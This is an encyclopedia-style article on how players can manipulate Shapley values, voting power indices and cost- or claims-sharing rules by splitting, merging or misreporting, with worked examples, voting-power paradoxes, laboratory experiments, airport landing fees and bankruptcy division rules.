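# Strategic manipulation of power indices and fair cost allocation

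## Coalitional games, the Shapley value and power indices

Cooperative game theory studies what groups can achieve together and how their members might divide the result. Partners can use its formulas to divide a profit, and users of a shared facility can use them to divide its cost. Political scientists use closely related formulas, called power indices, to measure the power of each member of a voting body. All these formulas depend on who the members are and what each contributes. Members often supply this information themselves, and a member who alters it can sometimes get a larger share of a gain or a smaller share of a cost without changing what it actually contributes. The best-known formulas date from the 1950s, and research on manipulating them runs from puzzles about voting weights in the 1970s to data markets in the 2020s.

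### Coalitional games and the Shapley value

A coalitional game consists of a set N of n players and a function v that gives the worth of every coalition, or subset of N. The worth v(S) is the total that the members of S can secure by working together without the other players. As Serrano (2007) explains in *Cooperative Games*, the function does not describe the choices by which a coalition reaches its total, and the model assumes that outsiders cannot stop the coalition from reaching it. The simplest version also assumes that players can use money to transfer payoff to one another one for one, so a single number is enough to describe each coalition. When the players share a cost instead of a gain, the function gives the cost of serving each coalition by itself.

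A workshop has an owner and two workers. The workers earn nothing without the owner, and the owner earns nothing alone. Each worker who joins the owner adds 100 to the day's profit, so all three together earn 200. If each player were paid the amount by which profit would fall without them, the owner would receive 200 and each worker 100. These payments total 400, which is more than the 200 available.

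The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a solution in 1953. It gives each player the amount that player adds on arrival (its marginal contribution), averaged over all possible orders of arrival. A worker adds 100 if the owner is already there and nothing otherwise. The owner arrives before a given worker in half of the orders, so each worker's average is 50. The owner is equally likely to find no workers, one or two already there, and so adds 100 on average. The shares of 100, 50 and 50 add up to the full 200.

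In general the Shapley value of player i is

$$\varphi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i. The fraction is the probability that, in a random order, the members of S come first and i comes directly after them: there are |S|! ways to order the players in front and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to order those behind, out of n! orders altogether. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the result as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

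The orders of arrival are one way to reach the formula, but Shapley derived it from axioms. He wrote down conditions for a fair division, four in Serrano's list, and proved that only one rule meets them all.

- The shares add up to v(N), the worth of the whole group.
- Two players who add the same amount to every coalition receive the same share (symmetry).
- If a group adds two games together, each player's share in the combined game is the sum of its shares in the two (additivity).
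- A player who adds nothing to any coalition, a dummy, receives nothing.

Game theorists usually call the condition on the total "efficiency". Serrano objects that the name is not quite right, since smaller coalitions working separately may sometimes produce more than the whole group. "Budget-balanced" is more exact for a rule that pays out or collects exactly the total. Some authors count three conditions instead of four because one condition can cover both the total and the dummies, as in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Shapley value*.

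Of these conditions, additivity is the weakest as a principle of fairness, and Serrano treats it as a mathematical convenience. Peyton Young showed in 1985 that the theorem doesn't need it, because the Shapley value is the only budget-balanced and symmetric rule in which a player's share depends only on that player's own marginal contributions. Neyman proved in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (1989) that the conditions single out the same formula even when they apply only to one game and the games that its subgames generate, so the result holds for a group that cares only about its own problem. Anyone who wants a different formula, perhaps one that is harder to manipulate, therefore has to give up one of the conditions.

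### Voting games and their indices

In a weighted voting game [q; w1, ..., wn], player i has weight wi, and a coalition wins if its total weight is at least the quota q. A winning coalition is worth 1 and a losing one 0, so a player's marginal contribution is 1 if its arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one, in which case the player is pivotal, and 0 otherwise. The model also applies outside parliaments. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) mentions software agents whose weights are the money, time or battery power they put into a task, with the amount the task needs as the quota.

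Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik applied the value to voting in 1954. The Shapley–Shubik index of a player is the Shapley value of the voting game, which is the share of orderings in which that player is pivotal. The indices add up to 1 but need not resemble the shares of votes. Serrano calculates them for parliaments of 100 seats in which 51 votes pass a bill. With one party of 35 seats and five parties of 13, the large party is pivotal only when it arrives third or fourth out of six, so its index is 1/3. Each small party has 2/15, so power roughly follows seats. With two parties of 48 seats and four parties of one seat, each large party has 0.3 and each tiny one 0.1. The tiny parties together hold 4 per cent of the seats but 40 per cent of the power, because a large party needs either its rival or three of them to pass a bill. With parties of 46, 46, 5, 1, 1 and 1 seats, the five-seat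 party has an index of 1/3, the same as each party of 46, and the single-seat parties are dummies.

The other common index counts coalitions and ignores the order in which players join them. Lionel Penrose introduced the idea in 1946, and the American lawyer John Banzhaf rediscovered it in 1965. Manipulation affects the index's two versions differently.

The raw Banzhaf index of a player is the share of coalitions of the other players for which that player is pivotal. With n players there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ such coalitions, including the empty one. The index is therefore the probability that the player's vote decides the outcome when every other player votes by tossing a fair coin. These probabilities need not add up to 1, so the normalised Banzhaf index divides each player's raw index by the sum of all players' raw indices. Many papers write "the Banzhaf index" without saying which version they mean.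 Aziz and colleagues use the normalised version because the raw version, though a better measure of a voter's actual chance of influencing a decision, has no fixed total and so is no use for sharing out resources.

The two versions correspond to two ideas of voting power, which Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *A Priori Voting Power*, call I-power and P-power. I-power is a voter's potential influence over the outcome, and P-power is a voter's expected share of a fixed prize that goes to the winners. In *Voting power measurement*, a history of the subject, Felsenthal and Machover (2005) argue that researchers who reinvented the concept several times conflated the two and improperly treated influence as if it were money that voters could hand to one another. The distinction also matters for manipulation, because a prize gives voters a motive for it and a measurement of influence does not.

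The Shapley value and the raw Banzhaf index are both semivalues, which assign each player a weighted average of that player's marginal contributions, with weights that depend only on the size of the coalition the player joins. With three players, the Shapley value puts weight 1/3 on joining nobody, 1/6 on joining each of the other two alone, and 1/3 on joining both. The raw Banzhaf index puts 1/4 on each of the four cases. The normalised Banzhaf index is not a semivalue, because one player's share also depends on how often the others are pivotal.

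### A merger worked through

The game [51; 50, 49, 1] appears often in teaching, and Brodie (2011), in *Power in Weighted Voting Systems*, calls it a famous example. The players are A (50 votes), B (49) and C (1). A wins with B, with C, or with both. B and C together have only 50 votes, so they lose.

There are six orders of arrival. The pivotal player is B in ABC, C in ACB, and A in the other four, so the Shapley–Shubik indices of A, B and C are 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6. For the raw Banzhaf index, A is pivotal for three of the four coalitions of the other players: B alone, C alone, and B with C. B is pivotal only for the coalition of A alone, since A and C already win without B, and C is likewise pivotal only for A alone. The raw indices are therefore 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, and dividing by their sum, 5/4, gives normalised indices of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. The player with 49 votes has the same power as the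 player with one vote on all three indices.

If B and C merge into a single player with 50 votes, the game becomes [51; 50, 50]. Neither player can win without the other, so each has 1/2 on every index.

| Index | A | B | C | B and C before merging | B and C after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Raw Banzhaf | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Normalised Banzhaf | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 1/2 |

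The pair's raw Banzhaf total does not change, because merging two players halves both their count of pivotal coalitions and the number of coalitions by which it is divided. The pair's normalised total rises only because A's raw index falls from 3/4 to 1/2. This reduces the sum of all the raw indices from 5/4 to 1, so the pair's unchanged 1/2 becomes a larger share of that sum.

Merging can reduce parties' combined power. In Serrano's parliament with two parties of 48 seats, the four single-seat parties have a combined Shapley–Shubik index of 0.4. If they merged, any two of the three remaining parties could pass a bill, and the new party's index would be 1/3.

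### Ways to change the reported game

The Shapley value and the power indices take the game as given, but the list of players, their weights, and the worth or cost of each coalition usually come from people who have an interest in the result. The axioms do not rule out manipulation of these inputs, since they do not constrain how a player's share compares with what it would receive under two names.

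They can even force the gain. Suppose a venture is worthless unless both of its partners take part. This is a unanimity game, with worth 1 if everyone is present and 0 otherwise, so symmetry and budget balance give each partner 1/2. If one partner enters as two companies, both indispensable, the same conditions give each of the three players 1/3, and the partner with two companies collects 2/3. The effect depends on the game, though. In the workshop, a worker who enters as two half-time workers, each adding 50 to the profit, receives 25 for each and gains nothing.

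The function v alone is not enough to predict such effects, because it gives the worth of sets of players but not what half a player could achieve. An analyst also has to know what each player owns and how the player can divide it. Weighted voting games are convenient here because the weights supply this information. The deception can be easy to carry out. Aziz and colleagues call false identities "virtually impossible to detect" in open, anonymous settings such as the internet. They add that a political party can do something similar publicly, by splitting in two before an election and choosing the two platforms to steer supporters between them.

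The main kinds of manipulation are these:

- In splitting, or false-name manipulation, one player enters as several identities that divide its weight or resources.
- In merging, several players enter as one and compare the bloc's share with the sum of their own earlier shares.
- In annexing, one player takes over another and compares the bloc's share with its own earlier share alone, so that B, by annexing C in the example above, goes from 1/6 to 1/2 on the Shapley–Shubik index.
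- A player overstates its weight, for instance by claiming to have put in more money or work than it did.
- A player misstates a cost that it bears, or the value that it places on a service, so as to pay less or receive more.
- A player hides a resource or a skill that it could have contributed.
- In replication, a player enters copies of the same resource under several identities.
- An organiser changes the quota or the membership, as when a rise in the quota from 51 to 100 in the example above makes all three votes indispensable and gives each player 1/3.

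A rule is false-name-proof if splitting never raises the manipulator's total, and merge-proof if merging never raises the total of the players who merge. It is strategyproof if no single player can gain by a false report, and group-strategyproof if no group can. When players share a cost, a gain means a smaller bill.

Members have a reason to manipulate a power index only if something depends on their share. If a political scientist publishes the indices of a council and nobody acts on them, a party that merges to raise its index gains only a higher figure. The incentive arises once an organisation distributes money, seats or access in proportion to the index. Suppose that A, B and C divide a fund of 1,000,000 by the normalised Banzhaf index. By merging, B and C raise their joint receipts from 400,000 to 500,000. Under the Shapley–Shubik index, the increase is from about 333,000 to 500,000.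 In both cases A bears the whole loss, although it still has 50 votes. Paying by the raw Banzhaf index would remove the pair's gain, but before the merger the organisation would owe its members 1,250,000 from a fund of 1,000,000.

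## Paradoxes of voting power, 1954 to 2010

Shapley and Shubik noticed in 1954 that one large voter among many small ones can hold more power than its share of the votes, as Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz recall in *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (2021). Over the following decades, political scientists and economists applied power indices to invented and real voting bodies and kept finding results that looked wrong, such as a party that lost seats and gained power. They called these results paradoxes and argued over whether the formulas or people's expectations were at fault. Computer scientists later pointed out that a member paid according to its index could deliberately produce some of these results.

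### Blocs with less power than their members

The paradox of size, which Shapley described in 1973 and the political scientist Steven Brams in 1975, is the closest to manipulation. It occurs when a bloc has less power than its members had separately, whereas Brams expected it to have at least as much. In [6; 2, 2, 1, 1] a bill needs every vote, so each of the four voters has an index of 1/4 under both Shapley–Shubik and normalised Banzhaf. If the two voters with one vote each merge, the game becomes [6; 2, 2, 2], and the bloc's index is 1/3, down from its members' combined 1/2.

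Aziz and colleagues run the same example in the other direction. When a voter with two votes in [6; 2, 2, 2] splits into two voters with one vote each, their combined share rises from 1/3 to 1/2. With the same weights but a quota of 5, the split lowers the share from 1/3 to 1/6 on the Shapley–Shubik index and to 1/4 on the normalised Banzhaf index. With a quota of 4, the share stays at 1/3.

The economist John Harsanyi described a bargaining version in 1977, which he called the joint-bargaining paradox. Three people must agree unanimously on how to divide 120, and a symmetric solution gives each of them 40. If two of them negotiate as one party, each of the two parties gets 60, so the pair receives 20 less than the 80 its members would have received separately.

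Abizadeh and Vetta (2022), in *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power*, explain these losses by pointing out that the members of a bloc give up the freedom to vote separately, and that extra votes bring diminishing returns once a side has enough to win. They therefore reject the expectation that a bloc should match its members' combined power, but they do expect it to be at least as powerful as its strongest member would be alone.

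### Quarrels and new members

Marc Kilgour in 1974 and Brams in 1975 described the paradox of quarrelling members, in which two voters gain power by refusing to join the same coalition. In the game [5; 3, 2, 2] with players A, B and C, A has a veto, and the winning coalitions are AB, AC and ABC. A is pivotal in all three, B only in AB and C only in AC, so the normalised Banzhaf indices are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. If B and C quarrel, ABC can no longer form. A is then pivotal in two coalitions, and the indices become 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. B and C gain even though each is still pivotal in only one coalition, because A's count falls and the normalised index divides each player's count by the total.

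The example depends on a strange voting rule, in which A and B win together but lose if C also supports them. Laruelle and Valenciano (2005), in *A critical reappraisal of some voting power paradoxes*, replace it with a quarrel that changes the rule so that one voter's vote always counts on the side opposite to the other's. The opposed voter then never gains on any measure of the kind that includes the Shapley–Shubik and raw Banzhaf indices. If the rule stays the same and one voter decides always to vote against the other, this can raise the opposed voter's chance of casting the deciding vote, but never its chance of getting the outcome it voted for.

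Brams and Paul Affuso described the paradox of new members in 1976, and the same game illustrates it. If a fourth voter with one vote joins [5; 3, 2, 2] and the quota stays at 5, the two-vote members can win together with the newcomer's help, so A loses its veto. The two-vote members' Shapley–Shubik indices rise from 1/6 to 1/4 each, although their share of the votes falls from 2/7 to 2/8. A less obvious case starts with a quota of 4, so that any two of the three original members can win and each has an index of 1/3. Adding the fourth voter and raising the quota to 5 increases the three-vote member's index to 5/12, even though that member and the newcomer can't win without a third member.

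The best-known real case is Luxembourg in the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community. In 1958 West Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each and Luxembourg one, and a proposal needed 12 of the 17 (Drouvelis, Montero and Sefton, 2009, *Gaining Power through Enlargement*). Luxembourg could change the result only if the other supporters had exactly 11 votes, which was impossible because every other country had an even number of votes. Luxembourg therefore had 5.9 per cent of the votes but no power on either index.

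The United Kingdom, Denmark and Ireland joined in 1973. The weights became 10, 10, 10, 10, 5, 5, 3, 3 and 2, with a quota of 41 out of 58, and Luxembourg's share of the votes fell to 3.4 per cent. Luxembourg was pivotal whenever the other supporters had 39 or 40 votes. No combination of the other members makes 39, but five make 40: the four large states, or any three of them with Belgium and the Netherlands. Luxembourg's raw Banzhaf index was therefore 5/256, or about 0.02, and its Shapley–Shubik index was 1/105, or about 0.01. When Greece joined in 1981 with five votes, the quota rose to 45 out of 63 and Luxembourg kept its two votes. The number of coalitions in which Luxembourg was pivotal rose to 26 out of 512, and its Shapley–Shubik index tripled to 0.03. That was close to its 3.2 per cent share of the votes, so the two enlargements mostly corrected an accident of the 1958 weights.

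This was unintended. In 1978 the European Commission wanted the next enlargement to "avoid any appreciable shift in the existing balance of power between Member States", so the governments kept the old members' weights and the percentage needed for a majority unchanged.

### Redistributed, donated and annexed votes

In 1978, Dietrich Fischer and Andrew Schotter presented the paradox of redistribution, in which a voter loses weight but gains power when weights are redistributed and the total weight and quota stay fixed. In [51; 52, 30, 18], the largest party decides everything and the others are dummies. If an election changes the seats to 44, 28 and 28, any two parties can win. The party that had 30 seats loses two, but its index rises from 0 to 1/3.

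The gain arose mainly because the largest party lost eight seats at the same time, which ended its control. The two lost seats had little to do with it. Felsenthal and Machover therefore proposed a stricter test with a single transfer of votes from one voter to another. The donation paradox occurs when the donor gains power by giving votes away, or the receiver loses power by accepting them. In their related bloc paradox, a voter that annexes another ends up with less power than it had alone.

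The normalised Banzhaf index fails both tests, as one pair of games shows. In [11; 7, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0] the largest voter is pivotal for 34 of the 64 coalitions of the others, and the counts for all seven voters add up to 72, so its normalised index is 34/72, or 0.472. If it gives one vote to the voter with none, the game becomes [11; 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1]. The largest voter is then pivotal for only 33 coalitions, but the total drops to 69, so its normalised index rises to 0.478. The same games in reverse show a bloc paradox, because a voter with six votes lowers its index from 0.478 to 0.472 by taking over a single-vote member. The raw Banzhaf index falls from 34/64 to 33/64 when the voter gives up a vote and rises back when it takes one over, as it should, so the rescaling causes both paradoxes. The differences are small here, but later work on annexation found stranger cases, in which taking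 over a smaller voter increases power more than taking over a larger one.

### Influence, prizes and postulates

Whether such a result is a defect depends on which of Felsenthal and Machover's two ideas the index is meant to measure: influence over the outcome or a share of a prize. In *Notions of A Priori Voting Power*, Machover admits that he and Felsenthal confused the two in their 1995 article. The sociologist James Coleman had pointed out the difference in 1971, with little effect.

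Voters can have influence without bargaining. Each voter judges a bill on its merits, the ballot can be secret, and the result applies to everyone however they voted. Influence also has an absolute size. Machover compares two bodies of seven equal voters. Under unanimity, a voter decides the outcome only if the other six all vote yes, which has probability 1/64 if they vote at random. Under simple majority, a voter decides the outcome if exactly three of the other six vote yes, which has probability 20/64. A voter therefore has twenty times as much influence under simple majority, though every voter in both bodies has one seventh of the total power.

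A prize requires bargaining, open voting, and agreements that bind the members of the winning coalition. The voting rule does not determine the size of the prize, so only shares of it are meaningful.

Machover treats the raw Banzhaf index as a measure of influence and the Shapley–Shubik index as a measure of a voter's share of a prize. He also counts the Deegan–Packel index as a prize index. It assumes that only winning coalitions with no member to spare will form, that all of these are equally likely, and that each divides the prize equally among its members. But he knows of no convincing bargaining model for more than two voters to justify any prize index. The classification of the Shapley–Shubik index is also less settled than he suggests, because Einy and Haimanko derive it without assuming that the shares add up to 1. They require instead only that one voter's gain in power be some other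 voter's loss, which makes it easier to read the index as a measure of influence too.

For an index of the prize kind, which must share out exactly the whole prize, Felsenthal and Machover developed a set of conditions that they call postulates:

- A dummy gets nothing, a dictator gets everything, and a voter with a veto gets no less than one without.
- A heavier voter gets no less than a lighter one.
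- A voter does not gain by giving votes to another.
- A voter does not lose by annexing another.
- If the smallest winning coalition has k members, a voter with a veto gets at least 1/k.
- Adding a new voter with a veto leaves the ratio between any two old voters' shares unchanged.

The second, third and fourth conditions eliminate several indices. According to Holler and Napel (2004), the Shapley–Shubik and raw Banzhaf indices meet all three. The normalised Banzhaf index fails on donation and annexation, and Felsenthal and Machover concluded in 1995 that it "must, at best, be regarded as seriously flawed". The Deegan–Packel index and the Public Good Index, which Holler helped to devise, fail all three conditions. Both count only winning coalitions in which every member is needed to win.

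The Shapley–Shubik index violates the last condition, on added vetoes, in a way Machover calls flagrant. In [5; 3, 2, 2] the shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, a ratio of 4 to 1 between A and B. If a new member joins whose consent every decision needs, the shares of A and B become 5/12 and 1/12, a ratio of 5 to 1. The ratio changes even though the relations among the old members seem unaffected, since the same groups of them win whenever the newcomer agrees.

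Felsenthal checked seven well-known indices in 2016, found that none met every postulate, and constructed one that does. It uses only the winning coalitions with the fewest members, treats them as equally likely and divides the prize equally within each. In [5; 3, 2, 2, 1] this gives 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 0, so the fourth voter gets nothing, although the two-vote members need its vote to win when the three-vote member opposes them.

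None of these conditions prevents voters from gaining by splitting, and the one about vetoes and smallest coalitions makes splitting profitable. If all k voters are indispensable, that condition gives each at least 1/k, and since the shares add up to 1, each gets exactly 1/k. A partner who enters a two-person venture as two indispensable companies therefore gains as much under Felsenthal's index as under Shapley and Shubik's.

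### Are they paradoxes at all?

Nobody in this debate defends all the original expectations. Felsenthal and Machover (1995), in *Postulates and Paradoxes of Relative Voting Power*, argued that most of the paradoxes were hardly paradoxical, and Machover dismisses the redistribution paradox as a red herring that surprises only an inexperienced observer. But he thinks an index is disqualified if it violates the expectations about donation or annexation.

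Laruelle and Valenciano go further and see nothing paradoxical in any of the cases they examine. They argue that an index depends on how voters behave as well as on the rule, and that every odd result has a plain explanation once an analyst specifies both. In one of their examples, three voters decide by majority, and voter 1 is decisive with probability 3/4. Voter 2 then promises always to vote as voter 1 does. This raises voter 1's probability of winning from 7/8 to 1 but lowers its probability of being decisive to 1/4, because voter 3 often agrees with the pair, whose two votes are already enough. The measure is right in both cases, and an observer who expected an ally to raise it had confused getting one's way with being decisive. They also doubt that postulates can select the best index, since very different measures satisfy most of them.

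Their argument is persuasive about measurement, but it doesn't help an organisation that pays by the index. The 1/2 that a voter in [6; 2, 2, 2] obtains by splitting is the correct Shapley–Shubik value for the four-voter game, and the organisation still pays the same party more for the same two votes.

Influence gives the party no such reason to split. Before the split, the party can block any bill, and its vote decides the outcome when both others vote yes. If its two halves always vote alike afterwards, the same bills pass and only its share of a fund changes. Gafni and colleagues defend the study of false names by arguing that splitting may not matter for influence, because the parts still vote as a bloc, but does matter when parties extract money, budgets or favourable regulation in return for their votes.

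### Laboratory tests of the new-member paradox

All of this assumes that real divisions of a prize follow the indices at least roughly. Montero, Sefton and Zhang (2005; journal version 2008) tested this in *Enlargement and the Balance of Power*, using the games of Brams and Affuso. In their experiment, 160 students at the University of Nottingham played ten rounds with changing partners and roles. In each round, groups of three or four divided 120 points, each worth 3 or 4 pence. Any member could propose a division at any time, and the first proposal to collect enough votes took effect. A group that failed to agree before a random deadline got nothing, but all 480 groups agreed.

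Drouvelis and colleagues (2010) repeated the three games with another 160 students and a stricter procedure, which David Baron and John Ferejohn had proposed in 1989 as a model of legislatures. The computer picked one member's proposal at random and the group voted on it. If the proposal failed, the computer picked again, for up to 20 rounds.

The researchers derived a theoretical prediction for this procedure by working backwards. In the last round the proposer can take everything, so each of three members expects 40 points before the draw. One round earlier, a proposer therefore needs to offer 40 points to only one partner. In the game with a veto, the strong member belongs to every winning coalition, so its expected payoff grows with each step back and reaches 118 points by the first round.

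The table gives the average points per member over all rounds.

| Game and member | Shapley–Shubik prediction | Free bargaining (Montero and colleagues) | Equilibrium of the random-proposer game | Random-proposer bargaining (Drouvelis and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [5; 3, 2, 2], strong | 80 | 80.6 | 118 | 69.5 |
| [5; 3, 2, 2], weak | 20 | 19.7 | 1 | 25.2 |
| [4; 3, 2, 2], strong | 40 | 46.2 | 40 | 41.4 |
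| [4; 3, 2, 2], weak | 40 | 36.9 | 40 | 38.9 |
| [5; 3, 2, 2, 1], strong | 50 | 59.7 | 44.8 | 52.8 |
| [5; 3, 2, 2, 1], weak | 30 | 27.3 | 30.4 | 29.8 |
| [5; 3, 2, 2, 1], new | 10 | 5.6 | 14.5 | 7.6 |

Both forms of the paradox appeared in both experiments. The weak members earned more once the newcomer had removed the veto, and the strong member earned more in the enlarged body than in the symmetric one. All four differences are statistically significant (p-values between 0.001 and 0.023) in tests that treat each separate pool of participants as one observation.

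Under free bargaining, the strong member gained by getting a larger share when it formed a coalition with one weak member, about 69 points compared with roughly 60 in the symmetric game. With random proposers, its share hardly changed, at 66 points compared with 64, but the strong member belonged to 85 per cent of the smallest possible winning coalitions instead of 63 per cent.

The exact predictions were less accurate. In the last four rounds of free bargaining in the enlarged game, the strong member earned 68.9 points and the newcomer 0.9, far from the 50 and 10 that both indices predict. With random proposers, the veto player never came near 118. But the participants learned to use their positions. About a third of the groups in each experiment split the points equally among all members in the first round, and only 4 per cent did in the last.

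The experiments support one assumption behind strategic manipulation, that changing a voting body's membership changes what its members earn, in the direction the indices predict. The researchers assigned the votes and added the fourth member themselves, so the participants could not split, merge or recruit a newcomer. A weak member facing a veto would have had reason to recruit one, because its earnings rose by 7.6 points under free bargaining when the fourth member joined, even though the newcomer kept whatever it won.

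If all members are equally likely to propose, the random-proposer model gives Luxembourg 4.8 per cent of the prize in 1958, when both indices gave it nothing, because even a member whose vote never matters sometimes gets to make the offer. Luxembourg's share rises to 6.3 per cent in 1973, as its power does under the indices, but falls to 4 per cent when Greece joins, and the six largest members gain slightly instead. Montero (2014) notes in *Postulates and paradoxes of voting power in a noncooperative setting* that the model's equilibrium also violates Felsenthal and Machover's requirement that adding a dummy should leave everyone else's power unchanged.

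### Cases in real voting bodies

Paradoxes of voting power occur quite often in real bodies, as measured by the indices. Montero and colleagues report Brams and Affuso's finding that every enlargement of the Council between 1973 and 1986 raised the Shapley–Shubik or Banzhaf index of some existing member. In *Paradoxes of Voting Power in Dutch Politics*, Van Deemen and Rusinowska (2003) used five indices to search thirteen seat distributions in the lower house of the Dutch parliament for the paradoxes of redistribution, new members and size. Aziz and colleagues also cite studies of real bodies by Kilgour and Levesque in 1984 and by Leech and Leech in 2005.

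Adrian van Deemen summarised the Dutch results in *Echte macht in de Tweede Kamer*, a 2002 article in the economics journal ESB. The redistribution paradox occurred with a frequency of about 0.41 on both the Shapley–Shubik and the normalised Banzhaf index. In 1994 the liberal VVD went from 22 to 31 seats, but its Shapley–Shubik index fell from 0.256 to 0.190. The Labour Party dropped from 49 seats to 37 in that election, and its index rose from 0.256 to 0.274. In 1977 the three largest parties had 53, 49 and 28 of the 150 seats and one third of the power each, while D66 had eight seats and no power.

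None of these accounts describes a party or government that split, merged or gave away votes in order to raise its index. Dutch voters changed the distribution of seats, and the Council's members were trying to preserve the balance of power. Van Deemen remarks that the redistribution paradoxes are hard to sell to politicians, which suggests that politicians were not planning around them.

Prizes may not follow the indices closely enough to make manipulation worthwhile. Evidence from European budgets is ambiguous. Drouvelis and colleagues cite figures in which Ireland, Italy and the United Kingdom received larger shares after Greece joined, but many other things changed at the same time. The Dutch cabinet of 2002 provides clearer evidence. Van Deemen calculated that dividing its 14 ministerial posts by either index would have given the Christian Democrats 8 and their two partners 3 each. The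 parties agreed on 6, 4 and 4, which is also the result of dividing the posts in proportion to their 43, 26 and 24 seats. A party that expects posts to follow seats gains nothing by splitting its seats between two names.

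## Merging and splitting in cost sharing and claims, 1973 to 2019

Parties rarely receive money according to their voting power, but formulas often determine what airlines pay for a shared runway and what creditors receive from a bankrupt firm. Airlines and creditors can often merge or split by registering under fewer or more names. Economists have studied this directly and found that, under mild conditions, the only way to divide a fixed sum that gives nobody a reason to merge or split is in proportion to claims.

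### The airport game

A large plane needs a longer runway than a small one, and small planes can use a long runway at no extra cost. The cost of serving a group of planes is therefore the cost of serving its largest member. Littlechild and Owen (1973), in *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case*, showed that a simple rule already proposed for landing charges gives exactly the Shapley value in such games. The rule cuts the runway into stretches and divides the cost of each stretch equally among the planes that need it. This gives the Shapley value because, when planes join the group in random order, a plane adds the cost of a stretch only if it joins before all the others that need that stretch, and each of them is equally likely to be first.

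Suppose three airlines need runways costing 6, 12 and 18, and they share one runway, splitting the cost of each stretch equally among the airlines that need it. Each airline pays 2 for the first stretch, the second and third pay 3 each for the next, and the third pays 6 for the last, so the shares are 2, 5 and 11. If the first two airlines merge, the merged company and the third airline each pay 6 for the first two stretches, and the third airline still pays 6 for the last. The merger lowers the first two airlines' total from 7 to 6 and raises the third airline's share from 11 to 12.

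Merging never raises a group's charges under this rule, and it lowers them whenever at least two members and at least one outsider need the same stretch. If m players need a stretch and s of them merge, they pay s/m of its cost before the merger and 1/(m − s + 1) afterwards, because they now count as one player. The first share minus the second has the same sign as (s − 1)(m − s), which is never negative. The rule is therefore not merge-proof. It is false-name-proof, because by the same arithmetic an airline that registers under two names never pays less.

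The gain from merging arises because each airline counts as one player. *Airport Problems* (2014), a survey of the subject, treats airlines this way and models ranchers who share an irrigation ditch with the same structure. Littlechild and Thompson (1977), in *Aircraft Landing Fees*, instead divided the cost of a runway among types of aircraft. Treating each landing as a player removes the gain. Suppose the three airlines make 10, 5 and 5 landings. The first stretch costs 0.30 for each of the 20 landings, the second 0.60 for each of the 10 that need it, and the third 1.20 for each of the last 5. The airlines pay 3, 4.5 and 10.5. If the first two merge, the new company still makes 10 landings with small planes and 5 with medium ones, so it still pays 7.5. It could reduce its bill only by flying less or flying smaller planes, and the airport can observe both.

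### Claims on a fixed sum

Barry O'Neill opened the modern study of claims in 1982 with an article on division problems in the Talmud. In a claims problem, a bankrupt firm leaves less than it owes, and a rule must divide what remains among the creditors. For example, two creditors might claim 100 and 50 when only 90 remains.

Two creditors claim 100 and 50, but there is only 90 to divide. The equal-awards rule gives everyone the same amount, except that nobody receives more than their claim, so each creditor gets 45. The equal-losses rule makes everyone lose the same amount, except that nobody loses more than their claim. The claims exceed the money by 60, so each creditor loses 30, leaving them with 70 and 20. The proportional rule pays the same percentage of every claim, in this case 60 per cent, so the creditors get 60 and 30.

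The Shapley value gives a fourth answer. In the usual game for this problem, the worth of a group of creditors is what would remain after it paid everyone else in full. The larger creditor is worth 40 alone, the smaller one nothing, and the two together 90, so the shares are 65 and 25.

If the larger creditor splits its claim into two claims of 50, there are three equal claims, and every rule that treats equal claims equally gives each of them 30.

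| Rule | Award to the claim of 100 | Award to the claim of 50 | Larger creditor's total after splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal awards | 45 | 45 | 60 |
| Equal losses | 70 | 20 | 60 |
| Shapley value | 65 | 25 | 60 |
| Proportional | 60 | 30 | 60 |

Creditors gain by splitting their claims under equal awards. Under equal losses they lose by splitting, so two creditors with claims of 50 each would gain by merging. The same can happen under the Shapley value, but splitting can also be profitable there. If only 40 remains for a creditor claiming 100 and another claiming at least 40, neither is guaranteed anything alone and each receives 20, but the first would receive 26.67 by splitting into two claims of 50.

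*Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem* (De Frutos 1999) gives a test for whether a bankruptcy rule prevents gains from merging or from splitting claims. The test applies to rules that are continuous, treat equal claims equally, and are consistent, meaning that if some creditors leave with their awards, the rule divides the remaining money among the others as before. Such a rule has a single parameter that rises with the money available, and at each value of the parameter a creditor's award depends only on that creditor's claim. Under equal awards, for example, the parameter is the common ceiling on awards. If the award is a convex function of the claim, each further unit of claim adds at least as much as the one before, so one large claim earns at least as much as its parts and splitting never increases a creditor's total award. If the function is concave, merging never increases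 the creditors' combined award. The function is concave for equal awards, convex for equal losses, and linear, and therefore both, for proportional awards.

The rule that Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler derived from the Talmud in 1985 can reward splitting when less than half of the total claims is available and merging when more than half is. It gives equal awards, capped at half of each claim, until the money reaches half of the total claims, and imposes equal losses after that. De Frutos gives an example with claims of 100, 200, 300 and 400. When 400 is available, the largest creditor receives 125 but would receive 175 by splitting into two claims of 200. When 700 is available, the two smallest creditors receive about 167 together but would receive 200 by merging.

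Often only one of these manipulations is practical. De Frutos observes that a bank can divide its claim by transferring parts of it to subsidiaries, and that a married couple may be able to file a joint tax return while a single taxpayer cannot file as two people. An organisation that needs to prevent only splitting can use equal losses, and one that needs to prevent only merging can use equal awards.

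Creditors can also transfer claims among themselves without merging or splitting. In *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations*, Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2005) consider claims of 1, 3 and 3 on a firm worth 6. Under equal awards, the creditors receive 1, 2.5 and 2.5. If the second creditor transfers one unit of its claim to the first, each creditor receives 2, and the pair's total rises from 3.5 to 4.

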